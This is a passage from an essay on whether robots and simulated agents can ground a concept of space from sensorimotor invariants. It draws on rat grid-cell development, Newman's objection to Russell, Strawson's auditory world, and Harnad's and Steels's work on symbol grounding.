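Despite these failures, Xie and Alanwar's next result suggests that a network can learn object permanence without acting. They trained the predicting part of the network for 3,000 more steps on artificial clips, chosen to teach permanence, in which a ball enters a box and the box later opens. Afterwards, the network predicted that the ball was still in the box in every test scene, up from 5 per cent. Its score on IntPhys also rose, from 84 to 93 per cent, but training without any containers produced a similar rise, so a high score on that test is weak evidence of object permanence. In *Training Object Permanence in World Models*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) have released 1.5 million training samples meant to teach video generators both permanence and solidity.

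These networks receive each piece of an image together with its place in the frame, so they fall under the action argument's exception for agents that already know something about space. Their results therefore don't refute that argument, but they do count against the broader claim that a learner needs a record of its own movements to learn about objects. Le Hir and colleagues' agent found no objects without such a record, but it had only scattered glimpses of its world. An ordered video supplies much of what it was missing.

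A defender of the argument could reply that the videos contain the effects of action, because whoever holds the camera turns it to follow the cook's hands. This is plausible, but anyone who says it concedes that the learner doesn't have to act, or even know which movements somebody else made. The reply is also untested, since the sets of training videos that Garrido and colleagues compared differed in subject and size as well as in how the camera moved.

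One of the networks Su and colleagues compared had learned from 472 hours of video from cameras on three young children's heads. The children's own movements shaped all of this footage, and the network still scored 50 per cent. Every network did badly on that test, so we can learn little from the result about the effect of the camera. A better experiment would film the same scenes with fixed and moving cameras, and give some networks a record of the camera's movements. Su and colleagues suggest training on videos that come with measurements of the wearer's motion, which would be a step in this direction.

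### A map before the first journey

Rats provide evidence against the first premise. Grid cells fire in a pattern that repeats across space, so a group of them with the same spacing indicates only where the animal is within one repeating tile. When the animal leaves the tile at one edge, the activity continues as if the animal had entered at the opposite edge. Joining the opposite edges of a sheet this way makes a torus, the surface of a doughnut, which is also the shape of the wraparound plane in Caselles-Dupré and colleagues' experiment.

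Guardamagna, Hermansen and colleagues (2026), in *Toroidal topology of grid-cell activity precedes spatial navigation during development*, recorded brain activity in rat pups and found a doughnut-shaped (toroidal) pattern in it as early as the tenth day after birth. At that age the pups could not yet see, hear or walk on four legs. A ring-shaped pattern, which in older animals tracks the direction of the head, was already present on the ninth day. According to an announcement by the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre, a neuroscience institute in London, the pups were asleep during the recordings. The pups began to explore at about 15 days, and over the following week the patterns gradually lined up with landmarks.

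Experience with walls and corners also matters less than one might expect. In *Grid cells in rats deprived of geometric experience during development*, Ulsaker-Janke, Waaga and colleagues (2023) raised rats in opaque spheres for their first few months. The rats still had grid cells, although these may have needed a few days in an ordinary environment to fire in a stable pattern.

These pups seem to have part of the structure of space before they have cancelled any displacement by moving. Terekhov and O'Regan can reply that rats are among the agents that know about space in advance, but then the argument applies only to agents that start without that knowledge.

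Another reply is that the pups had acted before the tenth day. Infant rats twitch constantly in their sleep, and *A transient feature of the inferior olive supports the development of cerebellar internal models* reports that one part of the brainstem in 12-day-old pups responds to signals from the pup's own twitches but not to signals from outside. *Sensory feedback synchronizes motor and sensory neuronal networks* mentions evidence that such movements also trigger activity in the hippocampus, where place cells are found. Twitches could therefore help to shape the map, though neither finding shows that they do. This reply keeps a role for action but gives up the first premise. A twitching leg doesn't move the pup to a new place or cancel a change in its surroundings, so if twitches build the map, they do so by some process other than compensation.

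Or one could say that the pup's ancestors acted, and that natural selection favoured brains suited to animals that move around. This is very likely true, but it turns a claim about what each agent must do into a claim about its lineage. An engineer could then copy the structure of such a brain into a robot that had never moved.

The early torus has the right kind of structure for a map, but its states do not yet depend on particular places, so it meets the second of the five requirements for grounding but not the first. Pezzulo and colleagues conclude that the system is largely preconfigured and that action then aligns it with the world. The timing fits this account, but pups open their eyes only shortly before they start exploring, so sight might also help align it. Experimenters could test this by carrying some pups around instead of letting them walk.

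In adult animals, movement seems to affect how the brain's map of space works. *Retrospective Grid Cells in the Medial Entorhinal Cortex Encode Past Paths* reports recordings of the same cells while an animal moved freely and while a motor carried it around the same arena. One type of grid cell lost its regular pattern completely during the motorised trips, though it still responded to the direction of the head. *Failure to detect entorhinal grid-like signals* reports no grid-like signal in people during passive navigation, but brain scans can miss a signal that is there. Both results are about using a map that the animal or person already has.

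### People who can hardly move

Even people born unable to walk or reach, who seem to provide the clearest test, may be able to turn their eyes and head, which counts as action under the second premise. So if they judge directions and distances well, that may not show that they learned about space without acting.

This reply is limited, because eye and head turns can cancel only some changes. The simulated head with two eyes could turn but not travel, and it found three dimensions instead of six. A person who can only turn her eyes can bring the image of a ball back to the centre of her view after it rolls to the left, but she can't restore the image's size after the ball rolls away from her. According to the argument, she should be able to learn about directions but not distances.

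If she judges distances well anyway, perhaps the person who pushes her wheelchair supplies the missing changes. In that case another person's actions can replace her own, as the robot's actions did for the computer that received its log. Otherwise she either learned about distance without cancelling changes, which would make the first premise false, or was born with some knowledge of it. Someone who had never controlled any movement, even of her eyes, would be a stricter test, but she could not show an experimenter what she knew.

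## Whether the invariants settle what the concepts are about

If an agent has learned every invariant it could, from its own actions or from a record of somebody else's, its internal states share the structure of the space around it. But a street map also shares the structure of a town, and it would fit any other town with the same layout. Grounding requires, among other things, that a state be about one thing and not another, and it is not obvious that invariants can meet this requirement. The clearest reason for doubt comes from Terekhov and O'Regan themselves, who imagined an agent that never moves and lives among sounds.

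### An agent that lives among sounds

*Space as an Invention of Active Agents*, inspired by Nicod's work, describes an agent with a single hair cell that vibrates in response to sound.

1. A steady note sounds. The cell vibrates most strongly when the note's frequency matches the cell's own natural frequency, and the sensor reading s gives the strength of the vibration.
2. The agent can stiffen or slacken the cell's attachment, which changes its natural frequency. A second reading, p, reports the stiffness.
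3. The agent tries every stiffness and lists s for each value of p. The list has a peak where the cell is in tune with the note.
4. The note changes, and the peak moves. The agent pairs each old value of p with the new value that gives the same s. These pairs make up a matching function φ, like those of an agent that moves.
5. A chord replaces the note, and then all its notes rise by the same interval, which musicians call transposing it. The agent finds the same φ as when a single note rises by that interval.

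For this agent, transposing a chord is a displacement, the musical scale is the unchanging medium, and the interval between two chords is their relative position. Terekhov and O'Regan compare its experience of music to a silent film, in which things appear, move around and disappear.

They did not simulate the agent, but a small calculation shows how closely it can resemble one that moves. Let x be the number of semitones between the cell's present tuning and its lowest one. Suppose the stiffness reading is p = x², and the cell's response to a note d semitones from its tuning is 1/(4 + d²), which is roughly the shape of a real resonance curve. A note then rises from 7 to 9 semitones above the cell's lowest tuning. The cell's response is 0.019 at p = 0 before the change and at p = 4 afterwards, so φ pairs 0 with 4. In the same way, it pairs 1 with 9 and 4 with 16.

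These are the same numbers that the light sensor sliding along a line under a lamp recorded when the lamp moved from 7 to 9. Because the records are identical, no program that uses only the records could produce different results for the two agents.

Terekhov and O'Regan give two general conditions for an agent to acquire such a notion. First, the agent must be able to change some quantity x that can be read unambiguously from p and that determines the sensation in any given surroundings. Second, the surroundings must change fairly often in ways that transform x, and these transformations must apply to all surroundings and form a group. Neither condition refers to space. Pitch meets both if the agent hears enough transposed chords, and Terekhov and O'Regan suggest that it might hear them in a piano exercise.

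They call the resulting notion of space "incorrect", because it corresponds to pitches and not to physical space.

### One dimension too many, or one too few

Agents that do move through space can also form a notion of space that doesn't match it. *Discovering space* considers two such cases without simulating them. In one, the agent can adjust the sensitivity of its light sensors, and it gains brightness as an extra dimension because brightness meets both conditions. If the light falls by half, doubling the sensitivity restores every reading, whatever the room contains, and two such changes combine into a third, as two shifts do. The agent would therefore interpret dusk as its surroundings moving away, and turning up its sensitivity as following them.

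The other agent is an arm that can move only in a plane, facing an object that can also move nearer or further away. The arm can't cancel a change in depth, so it treats the change like a change of colour. *Discovering space* compares this to how people see a rotating four-dimensional cube as a three-dimensional object changing shape. Terekhov and O'Regan speculate that physical space may have more than three dimensions, and that people experience the extra dimensions as non-spatial properties because no human movement can compensate for changes in them.

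According to *Discovering space*, both notions suit the agents that have them, because the arm can do nothing about depth anyway and the other agent can deal with a change in brightness just as it deals with a displacement. This is a good defence of the notions' usefulness, but it implies that the invariants correspond to whatever changes an agent can cancel, which may be more than space, less than space, or nothing spatial at all.

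### The argument from shared structure

These cases suggest an argument against the idea that invariants alone can ground a concept of space:

1. The agent's concepts get their content only from the invariants it has learned.
2. The invariants fix only a structure, such as how changes combine.
3. Different domains, such as places and pitches, can share that structure.
4. So the invariants do not make the agent's concept a concept of space.

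The argument applies equally to the agent with the light sensor and the one with the hair cell, because their records are the same. If its premises are true, nothing makes either agent's concept about one domain and not the other, and the argument doesn't show that either concept is about pitch.

Terekhov and O'Regan might not mind, since they think that space could be a construct that simplifies sensory input. But then it is hard to see why they call the sound-only agent's notion incorrect. It is accurate as a notion of pitch, and it could be incorrect only if it was supposed to be about physical space, which nothing in the agent's experience suggests.

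### Newman's objection to Russell

Philosophers have argued about the second premise since the 1920s. In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell claimed that people can infer the structure of the outside world from their perceptions, but not what it is like in itself. Someone who hears notes of different pitches, for example, can infer that their causes form a series in some respect, but not what that respect is.

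In *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, Newman (1928) replied that this amounts to knowing almost nothing. His objection depends on what "structure" means. Suppose that among four people, the only pairs who know each other are Ann and Bob, Bob and Cal, Cal and Dee, and Dee and Ann. Four dots on a circle, with lines joining neighbours, have the same structure, because the lines match the acquaintances one for one.

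Now suppose someone reports only that there are four things in a box and that some relation joins them in a ring. The things might be a cup, a shoe, a fork and a key. We can call two of them "linked" if they are next to each other in that list, and count the key as next to the cup. The four things then form a ring. Since we can do this with any four things, the person has told us only that there are four of them. Newman argues that, in the same way, someone who says that the world has a certain structure under some unknown relation tells us only how many things it contains.

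One could reply that "linked" is an artificial relation and that Russell meant real ones. Newman answers that real relations are nearly as easy to find. Suppose the required structure joins one event to each of three others but joins none of those three to each other. If the first event is named a and the others α, β and γ, the relation "has a name from a different alphabet" has this structure, and it is more than a list of pairs. Russell could insist on an important relation, but he claimed to know only which things these relations hold between, so he had no basis for calling one more important than another.

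Russell conceded the objection in a letter to Newman, quoted in *The Concept of Structure in The Analysis of Matter* by Demopoulos and Friedman, in which he called his own claim "either false or trivial". He said he had always assumed that perceived and unperceived events could be neighbours in space and time, and that people can perceive this relation. Newman had proposed a similar repair, that people directly understand what it is for two unperceived events to be causally next to each other. Demopoulos and Friedman think Russell never explained how, on his own theory, anyone could know this.

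### What the agent's actions add

A naive agent is better off than Russell in one respect. It can work with a particular relation, between the commands it sends and the readings they bring, rather than having to say that some unknown relation exists. What it learns about this relation could also have been false. When Terekhov and O'Regan stretched an arrangement of lights as well as shifting it, the matching functions lost nearly all their pairs. If finding an invariant were as easy as finding a relation among four things in a box, stretching would have made no difference.

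Some later philosophers defend structural knowledge on similar grounds. *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!* distinguishes two readings of Russell. On the first, people know only that some relations with the right structure exist, which amounts to knowing how many objects there are. On the second, they know how the objects are actually related but not what the objects are, which is still a great deal to know. Votsis, in *Is Structure Not Enough?*, argues that Newman never shows structural knowledge to be uninformative, and that it may be the most anyone can hope for. The second reading fits the naive agent well, since the agent knows how its commands and readings are related but nothing about what lies between them.

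The objection applies again if the agent is supposed to know more than that. Suppose the agent with the light sensor guesses that some outside quantity x exists, which p indicates and on which s depends. But p itself fits this description. If x is p, then p indicates it perfectly, s depends on it through the sensorimotor map, and φ takes the place of the displacement. The guess therefore adds nothing to the agent's records. Demopoulos and Friedman similarly conclude that Russell's view collapses into phenomenalism, the view that statements about the world reduce to statements about perception.

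A worn muscle would give the agent some reason to treat x as something more than p. If wear changed the value of p at every position, all the matching functions would change, and an agent that had identified x with p would have to conclude that thousands of separate laws had changed at once. If it instead took p to be a gauge of something else, it could repair all the functions by correcting the gauge. This is a good reason to believe in a quantity behind the readings. But an agent with a worn hair cell would have the same reason, and the quantity behind its readings would be pitch.

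So the second premise is too strong if "structure" is meant in Newman's sense. The agent also learns from the invariants how its own commands affect its readings. The argument requires only the weaker claim that the invariants don't identify the domain through which the commands take effect, and that claim still holds.

### Strawson's world of sounds

In *Individuals* (1959), the British philosopher P. F. Strawson asked instead whether a being that only hears could think of sounds as existing when it doesn't hear them. His student Gareth Evans later named the being Hero. Strawson argued that Hero would have to be able to stop hearing a sound and later recognise it as the same one, not just another like it. People can do this with objects because an object can be somewhere in space while they aren't perceiving it.

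Santarcangelo and Terrone (2015), in *Sounds and Other Denizens of Time*, explain Strawson's substitute for space, the "master-sound", a tone of constant loudness and varying pitch that Hero always hears. Other sounds come and go as its pitch changes, as radio stations do when someone turns the dial. If a tune fades as the master-sound rises and returns when it falls back, Hero can take the tune to have been playing all along at the position marked by the original pitch. The stiffness reading could mark positions in the same way for the agent with the hair cell.

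Evans objected that "the anthem is playing at this pitch" might mean only that Hero would hear the anthem if the master-sound had this pitch. Hero's beliefs would then be about his own experience. Taking x to be p raises the same difficulty.

Evans also argued that the master-sound explains how a sound comes within Hero's hearing, but not how it exists unheard. An unheard sound has to keep the power to be heard, and Evans thought that this power must rest on properties that don't depend on anyone perceiving them. He thought the only such properties people could make sense of were those of matter that fills space, such as shape, size and position.

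In *Objectivity Without Space*, Mandik points out that Evans doesn't seem to argue for this last step. Perhaps something must support the power to be heard, but Hero could think of that thing without thinking of it as spatial. Mandik also doubts that Hero needs an ordered dimension. If the master-sound were sometimes a washing machine, sometimes a saxophone and sometimes a crying baby, Hero could still count a tune as the same one whenever it came with the crying.

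Pacherie (2001), in *Peut-on penser l'objectivité sans l'espace?*, improves Strawson's world of sounds instead. She thinks Strawson went wrong by using pitch both to describe a sound and to locate it. In her version, the things in Hero's world are clusters of neighbouring notes, each with its own width, timbre, loudness, density and speed. Pitch only gives a cluster's location, so two exactly similar clusters can exist at different pitches. The clusters slide up and down the scale without jumping, so Hero can follow one.

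Hero can hear roughly one octave at a time and can move along the scale. Pacherie suggests that he might lack absolute pitch, so that he could locate a cluster only by its distance from others. Then his belief about a cluster's location would no longer reduce to what he would hear at a particular pitch.

Her Hero could conceive of a world that exists independently of him, and most of his beliefs about it could be true. That is more than the third premise requires. It suggests that pitch could serve both as a space for an agent's movements and as a place for things the agent isn't sensing. Hero's world would still not be spatial, and Strawson claimed only an analogue of space for his.

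### Causes and purposes

Many philosophers would reject the first premise, that content comes only from the learned invariants. According to causal theories of content, what a state is about depends on what produces it. If two photographs of identical twins look exactly the same, each is still a photograph of the twin who stood in front of the camera. Similarly, one agent's functions would be about the displacement of lamps, because lamps produced them, and the other's would be about the transposition of chords, even if neither agent could tell the difference.

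This settles the choice between places and pitches but leaves others open. When the light sensor slides along its line, the muscle stretches and a current changes. The sensor's position, the stretch and the current normally vary together, so p could represent any of them. The forum post *Bridging syntax and semantics, empirically* describes a neural network that has learned to sort pictures of black cats from pictures of white dogs. Its output is as good a sign of "black" as of "cat", and the two can be told apart only by showing the network a white cat or a black dog.

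The post proposes that an internal variable is a symbol for something in a given set of environments if the variable can be used to predict that thing well in them. An experimenter could therefore test what the light agent's functions are about by replacing its muscle with one that stretches differently. Once the agent had relearned its functions, they would again match up the sensor's places relative to the lamps, however the new muscle stretched. This would be evidence that the functions are about place rather than muscle, but the result depends on which environments the experimenter tries.

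*A Relational Response to Newman's Objection to Russell's Causal Theory of Perception* (2013) argues that Newman's objection can be extended to every causal theory of perception, so appealing to causes may not fully avoid it.

On function-based theories, held by Ruth Millikan and other philosophers, a state is instead about whatever it has the function of tracking, and it gets this function from a history of selection. A frog's visual system fires when something small and dark flies past. This response evolved because the small dark things that earlier frogs ate were mostly flies, so on one version of the theory it represents flies, even when a thrown pellet triggers it.

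A naive agent has no ancestors. Its designers have purposes, but if those fix the content, the meaning comes from outside the agent, which was Müller's complaint about other robots. Learning is a better candidate because, like natural selection, it keeps some states and discards others. In networks that learn by prediction, learning keeps a code because it helps predict the next reading. On this theory, the code's function may therefore be to track readings, in which case it would not be about space.

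A different task could change that. Suppose a robot's battery runs down unless it reaches a charger, and the robot drops any code that leads it to the wrong spot. It then keeps its codes because they get it to the right place. If the hair cell's agent drew its energy from notes it was in tune with, it would keep its codes because they got it to the right pitch. The two agents could learn the same invariants, but their needs would determine what their codes were about. This fits Steels's view that meaning requires a task, and it implies that a drive to predict is not enough to give an agent a concept of space.

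### Whatever plays the role of space

One could also accept all three premises and question the conclusion. The philosopher David Chalmers has defended spatial functionalism, the view that space is whatever plays the role of space. On this view, if a woman has spent her whole life in a perfect simulation and believes that her kitchen is down the hall, her belief is true. The hall and the kitchen consist of computation, and it doesn't matter that their data may be scattered across many memory chips.

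This matters for research on naive agents, because most of them exist only in simulations. The tray, the retina and the lamps in Terekhov and O'Regan's experiments were numbers in a program. If the agent with the hair cell has a false notion of space because pitches are not physical places, then their agent on the tray has a false notion for the same reason. Anyone who thinks the tray agent's notion is true, because its coordinates played the role of space, has to ask whether pitch could play that role too.

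The answer depends on how much the role includes. If it includes only changes that combine like shifts along a line, then pitch and the setting of a volume knob are both spaces. But space plays a larger role in people's lives. A cup can't be where a jug already is, and it can't get from the table to the shelf without passing through the places between. Neither constraint applies to pitch, since two violins can play the same note at once and a tune can leap an octave without touching the notes between. A simulated kitchen can reproduce the larger role in full, while music as people know it reproduces little of it.

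Chalmers's view therefore supports the claim that robots in detailed simulations can have concepts of space, but it gives little support to the same claim about the simplest agents. An agent that has learned only about shifts along a line knows no more about the role of space than the agent with the hair cell does, even if the line is in a real room.

### Richer agents have fewer rival interpretations

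One could therefore challenge the third premise by giving the agent more to learn. Places and pitches share a structure when the agent can only slide along a line, but the resemblance weakens once it can turn. A person facing north who steps forward and then turns left ends up north of where she started, but if she turns left before stepping, she ends up to the west. *Discovering space* notes that turns also differ from shifts because a full turn leads back to the start and every turn leaves some points in place.

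Nothing in ordinary music behaves like this. An agent that controls the pitch and sensitivity of its cell can change these two dimensions in either order with the same result. No action converts a semitone into a step in loudness the way a quarter turn converts a step forward into a step sideways. For the same reason, an agent that could turn would have reason to separate the brightness dimension from the others.

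When one object hides another, the agent gets a further clue. If a cup hides part of a jug, someone who walks round them will find the jug hiding the cup. A loud note can drown out a soft one, but the listener can't reverse this by moving along the scale. Such clues might also help the arm that is confined to a plane. It would sometimes lose sight of one object behind another, and this would be easier to explain with a dimension that it can't move in.

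Having several senses gives the agent further evidence about which changes are spatial. Stepping towards a ringing bell changes both what a person sees and what she hears, whereas turning up a camera's sensitivity affects only the camera. An agent could therefore treat a change as spatial only if the movements that cancel it in one sense also have lawful effects in the others. Philipona and colleagues' simulated rat had eyes, ears and whiskers, so it had the information for this test, but their formula for counting dimensions did not compare the senses.

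Some questions stay open however much the agent learns. *Discovering space* accepts that its agent can't discover the unit of length or which way up its map should go, but these are conventions that the agent doesn't need. A more serious limit is that an engineer could build a world of sounds whose pitches and volumes changed according to exactly the same rules as space. A computer running a simulated room does much the same with numbers. Richer experience rules out the alternatives to space that an agent is likely to meet, such as ordinary music, but not those designed to match it. People can't rule those out from experience either, so it would be unfair to require it of a robot.

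### Misrepresentation and misprediction

An agent that has a concept of space should also be able to be wrong about space. The best candidate so far for an error by the agent's own standard is the robot in the square room. It treated four directions as one until somebody hung up a picture and its prediction failed. But the robot may have been wrong only about its next sensor reading, not about directions.

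The two kinds of error can occur separately. If a lamp burns out, the robot's prediction fails even though its map of the room is perfect. Before the picture went up, all the robot's predictions succeeded, but it was already mistaken if its states were about directions. At dusk, the agent with adjustable sensitivity tracks its surroundings as if they were receding, and none of its predictions fail. An agent that checks only the gap between expected and actual readings can't detect any of these differences.

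An agent does better if it can work out what went wrong. Terekhov and O'Regan's agent does this in part, by judging whether a ring of lights has changed shape or only moved. But it doesn't consider that it might be mistaken about its own sensor or functions.

Strawson thought this further step would defeat Hero, who could not tell whether his hearing had failed or the sound had faded. Pacherie reports that Evans thought the two ideas have to support each other. Hero needs some view of the world to judge whether he was in a position to hear a sound, and he needs that judgement to form his view of the world. Evans accepted such circles in principle, because people depend on one when they work out where they are. But he objected to a circle so small that Hero's only evidence that he can hear a sound is that he hears it.

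Pacherie adds landmarks to the circle. If Hero can hear a cluster that seldom moves, he should also hear the cluster that was next to it. If he doesn't, the second cluster has probably gone. In the same way, a woman who reaches for a chair in the dark and finds nothing may feel for the wall before deciding whether she is lost or someone has moved the chair. *Bridging syntax and semantics, empirically* has a similar example, in which a person who wants the true temperature moves a thermometer out of the sun, while a thermostat uses the reading as it is.

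An agent that behaved like the woman would have a belief about where it was, and evidence that could overturn it. Correcting that belief would change what it expected from every other movement, so its mistake would be more than a bad guess about one reading. It seems fair to call the mistake misrepresentation by the agent's own standard. Monty does part of this when it drops a guess about where its sensor is on an object, but its designers gave it the coordinates it uses for those guesses. None of the naive agents described so far has been shown to do it.

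The agent with the hair cell could behave in the same way. It might expect a chord at a certain stiffness, find nothing, check the neighbouring notes and conclude that its tuning had slipped. It would then have discovered its own mistake about where it was. But no one could tell from its records whether it had lost its place in a room or on a musical scale. They would have to look at what its sensor was responding to.

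## From learned structure to symbols and words

An agent whose internal states represent places in a room may still have no symbols. A person can say that the cup is left of the jug, deny it, or be told it by someone in the next room, and each of these abilities requires more than an accurate map.

### Looking for symbols in the experiments

Harnad uses the word "symbol" only for arbitrary tokens combined according to explicit rules. His example of a system without symbols is a thermostat. It behaves as if it followed the rule "turn on the furnace below 70 degrees", but it contains no statement of that rule, so it has no separate part for "below" that it could reuse in another rule.

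Most of the agents described so far don't meet this definition, because their states are not arbitrary. In the network that Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz trained, nearby positions have similar codes, so the codes are more like a map than like words. Terekhov and O'Regan's matching functions combine by a rule, but each function lists what a displacement does to the agent's body readings, so it isn't arbitrary. Monty attaches arbitrary names to mugs and forks, but its designers supplied the names, and in their tests Monty did not combine them into anything longer.

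Godon and colleagues' robot comes closest. Its seven commands could have any labels, and its program can calculate what a string of them would do. When its command for moving left was missing, the robot replaced it with a string of other commands. This resembles a dictionary entry that explains one word with three others, except that the robot had learned from experience what each of the three did. But the robot has tokens only for its own movements, not for the cup or the jug, so it can't express that one is left of the other.

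### Four ways to have "left of"

A robot that can put its hand down to the left of a jug has a skill, but it may not be able to use the relation "left of" in any other way. If it gives the same response whenever one object is to the left of another, whatever the objects are, it has a perceptual category. There is no sharp boundary between skills and categories, because the response can be an action instead of a name. Harnad (2005), in *Language and the game of life*, counts fleeing from one kind of thing and eating another as ways of categorising them.

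With a concept of "left of", the robot could think of any object it knows as left of any other, even when neither is in view and even when the thought is false. It has a symbol if it uses an arbitrary token for the relation and combines that token with others to make a claim. A child can have the concept before she learns the word for it, and a parrot can say "left" without having the concept.

*Acquiring Grounded Representations of Words with Situated Interactive Instruction* (Mohan, Mininger and colleagues, 2012) describes a robot arm that learns the phrase "right of". The arm moves foam blocks around a table under a depth camera, while an instructor types sentences and clicks on blocks in the camera's image. The words are arbitrary, so an instructor could teach the arm that "red" refers to a shape. But the arm learns "right of" by choosing a combination of spatial relations from a fixed,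 built-in set, which includes whether two blocks line up along an axis. The robot therefore learned words for spatial knowledge that its designers had supplied, unlike the naive agents, which learned about space but have no words.

Gareth Evans proposed a test for concepts in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). Someone who can think that a is F and that b is G must also be able to think that a is G. For example, if she can think that the cup is chipped and that the jug is full, she can also think that the cup is full. If she couldn't, there would be little reason to say that part of her first thought was about the cup. The same goes for relations, so anyone who can think that the cup is left of the jug can also think that the jug is left of the cup.

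Laflaquière and Hemion's agent would fail this test. It stores only the transitions it has experienced, so if one pattern has always appeared to the left of another, it can't represent the opposite arrangement, even to reject it. Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz's network does a little better, because its predictor accepts any pair of position codes with any sensation, including new combinations. But they did not measure whether its predictions for these are right.

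The test is strict. A dog can presumably notice that the cat is up the tree, but it probably can't think of the tree as being up the cat. Evans would conclude that the dog has something less than a concept. A less strict test could treat recombination as a matter of degree, as Quigley and Maynard do when they test whether a robot can handle new combinations of familiar words.

### Harnad's route from horses to zebras

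Harnad's own solution to the grounding problem builds up to recombination in stages. It starts with people's ability to tell horses apart by sight and to recognise something as a horse.

A system can tell two horses apart by keeping an analogue copy of each sensory pattern, laying one over the other and measuring how far they differ. Harnad calls these copies icons. Icons do not help the system recognise something as a horse, because there are too many of them and the icons of horses blend into those of mules and donkeys. To recognise a horse, the system needs a detector that keeps only the features that separate horses from whatever it might confuse with them. Harnad suggests that a neural network could learn this detector from icons paired with feedback about their names.

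The system can now say "horse" whenever it sees one. Harnad insists that this is still not a symbol. The response doesn't mean "this is a horse", because the system has nothing that works like "this" or "is", and all it has is an "inert taxonomy". The names become symbols when the system can string them together into statements about what belongs to what, as in

zebra = horse & stripes.

The new word inherits its grounding from the old ones, so the system can recognise the first zebra it sees. Harnad thinks the rest of a language could grow in the same way.

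If somebody painted stripes on a horse, the definition would pick out the wrong animal. Harnad replies that categories are provisional, and that people revise them when they meet a case their present features can't separate. He also concedes that the system would need words such as "and", "or", "some" and "all" before it could use any definition, and that these would probably have to be innate.

The zebra is also an easy case because the order of the words doesn't matter. "Horse and stripes" means the same as "stripes and horse", so the system only has to check for both. But "the cup is left of the jug" changes its meaning when the nouns swap places, so a system that understands it has to keep track of which object has which role. Harnad's example doesn't show how a system would do this.

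Learning a category also changes the distances between icons. Harnad describes small networks that first learned to reproduce lines of eight different lengths and then learned to sort them into short and long. After the networks learned to sort, their internal codes for lines in the same category were closer together, and those for lines in different categories were farther apart. An agent that learned to sort places into "left" and "right" might distort its map in the same way, so that equal steps no longer had equal lengths on the map. It could avoid this by keeping the map fixed while it learned to attach the words to it.

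### Learning by being told

Cangelosi and Harnad, in *The Adaptive Advantage of Symbolic Theft over Sensorimotor Toil*, tried to show what a learner gains from words. Their simulated foragers live on a 20-by-20 grid with 40 mushrooms. A forager should eat mushrooms with spotted tops and mark the location of those with dark stalks. If a mushroom has both features, the forager should also return to its location later. The mushrooms' three other features are irrelevant.

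A small neural network controlled each forager, and the program corrected the network after every action. In each generation, the 20 most successful of the 100 foragers had five offspring each, which inherited their parent's starting connections with random changes, but nothing the parent had learned. Every forager first learned to eat and mark from the mushrooms' features, and to make a call for each action. It then learned when to return, either as a "toiler", which again learned from the features, or as a "thief", which got no features and heard only another forager's calls.

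Over ten runs, the best thieves returned correctly to an average of 54.7 mushrooms and the best toilers to 44.1. When Cangelosi and Harnad mixed 50 of each in one population, the thieves replaced all the toilers in fewer than ten generations.

These numbers are weak evidence for learning by description. The program corrected the thieves' mistakes just as it corrected the toilers', so the thieves also learned by trial and error. Nobody told them that a mushroom to eat and mark is a mushroom to return to, so they had to learn it from their mistakes. Their problem was also easier, because three units for the calls replaced the five features, and all the mushrooms of one kind had the same call.

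Cangelosi and Riga (2006), in *An Embodied Model for Sensorimotor Grounding and Grounding Transfer*, came closer to teaching by description. They simulated robots with two arms and four wheels. A robot first learned eight basic actions and their names by imitating a demonstrator, for example "close left arm" and "move forward". It then received five definitions, such as

grab = close left arm + close right arm,

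and after that three more that built on the new words, such as "carry", which combines "grab" with "move forward".

The demonstrator never shows the robot how to grab anything. To learn "grab", the robot's network runs the command "close left arm" with its output disconnected from the motors, and stores the forces it would have applied. It then activates the new word "grab" and adjusts its connections so that the output moves towards the stored forces. The network does the same with "close right arm".

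In all ten runs the robots learned every action. The average error in the final posture was 0.08 for the basic actions, 0.05 for the five defined from them and 0.09 for the last three. The robots therefore ended the defined actions about as accurately as the ones they had copied, but they followed the ideal movement less closely along the way.

Here too the designers helped, by dividing the network's middle layer into separate groups for different parts of the body so that the names of actions could combine. Earlier work had suggested that networks need such a division for this kind of task. The program also discards "is" and "and" and treats every definition as an instruction to combine two actions. It cannot express a relation like "left of", in which order matters. The network's only inputs are words, so a robot told to grab would close its arms whether or not there was anything between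 them.

### Naming games

Cangelosi and Riga's robots learned words from somebody who already knew them. Steels wanted agents to invent their own. *Grounding adaptive language games in robotic agents* describes a naming game in which a speaker uses words to pick out an object in a scene it shares with a hearer. The two can point at things to get started. Steels and Tony Belpaeme simulated a version with colours, in which a round goes roughly as follows.

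1. Two agents from a population see the same few patches of colour, and the speaker chooses one.
2. The speaker looks for a colour category that fits this patch and none of the others. If it has none, it creates one or adjusts an old one.
3. It says the word that it links most strongly with the category, or invents a word.
4. The hearer finds the category that it links with the word and points to the patch that fits.
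5. If this is the right patch, both agents strengthen the links they used. If not, the speaker points to the patch it meant, and the hearer changes its links.

No agent can access another's internal states. Most early rounds fail because different agents have invented different words. Over many rounds, the successful links between words and categories grow stronger, and the population settles on a shared vocabulary without any agent in charge. Using words together also makes the agents' categories more similar. Agents that talked ended up with colour categories that matched better than those of agents that learned separately from samples of the same scenes.

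Steels claims that symbol grounding is a solved problem and treats the agents' growing success in the games as the objective test of that claim. Harnad objects that guessing the speaker's patch counts as success only "by fiat". In his view, categories come from the consequences of getting things wrong, as when a forager eats a toadstool, and nothing happens to an agent that guesses the wrong colour. He adds that two creatures looking at the same patches would hardly need language, since they could point. Harnad's objection is close to Müller's question of who the success is for.

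Harnad's own foragers are open to the same objection, because he and Cangelosi wrote the formula that awards them points for treating mushrooms correctly. Steels can fairly reply that his team decided that agreement counts as success, but not which sound goes with which colour, or where one colour ends and the next begins. If a goal need not have a meaning, the agents worked out the meanings themselves, though the experimenters supplied the goal.

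That answers the objection that the programmers supplied the meanings, but not the objection that the agents have nothing to gain or lose. Experimenters could give them something to lose by making them depend on each other's help. Steels describes a person who asks for the wine and gets the vinegar, after which both people have learned something about the bottles. If a robot asked for a charging cable and got a broom, its battery would run down, which might give it a similar reason to care about the word.

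Another of Harnad's objections is harder to answer. The games produce names, but he thinks language is mainly used to describe things the hearer has not encountered. People can describe a chair in many ways, but hardly anyone can replace "red" with a description. A word in the game also only has to distinguish one patch from the others on view, while a name for a kind has to distinguish its members from everything else the agent might encounter.

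### When the cup is not there

Descriptions are most useful when the thing they describe is absent, so a symbol has to work outside the situation that gave it its meaning. The cognitive scientist Giovanni Pezzulo, who developed this point with Cristiano Castelfranchi, thinks that close coupling between an agent and its surroundings is not enough to explain how this happens. While a robot tracks a ball, sensory input from the ball keeps the robot's internal state connected to it. It is harder to explain how the robot could keep that connection while planning to fetch the ball tomorrow.

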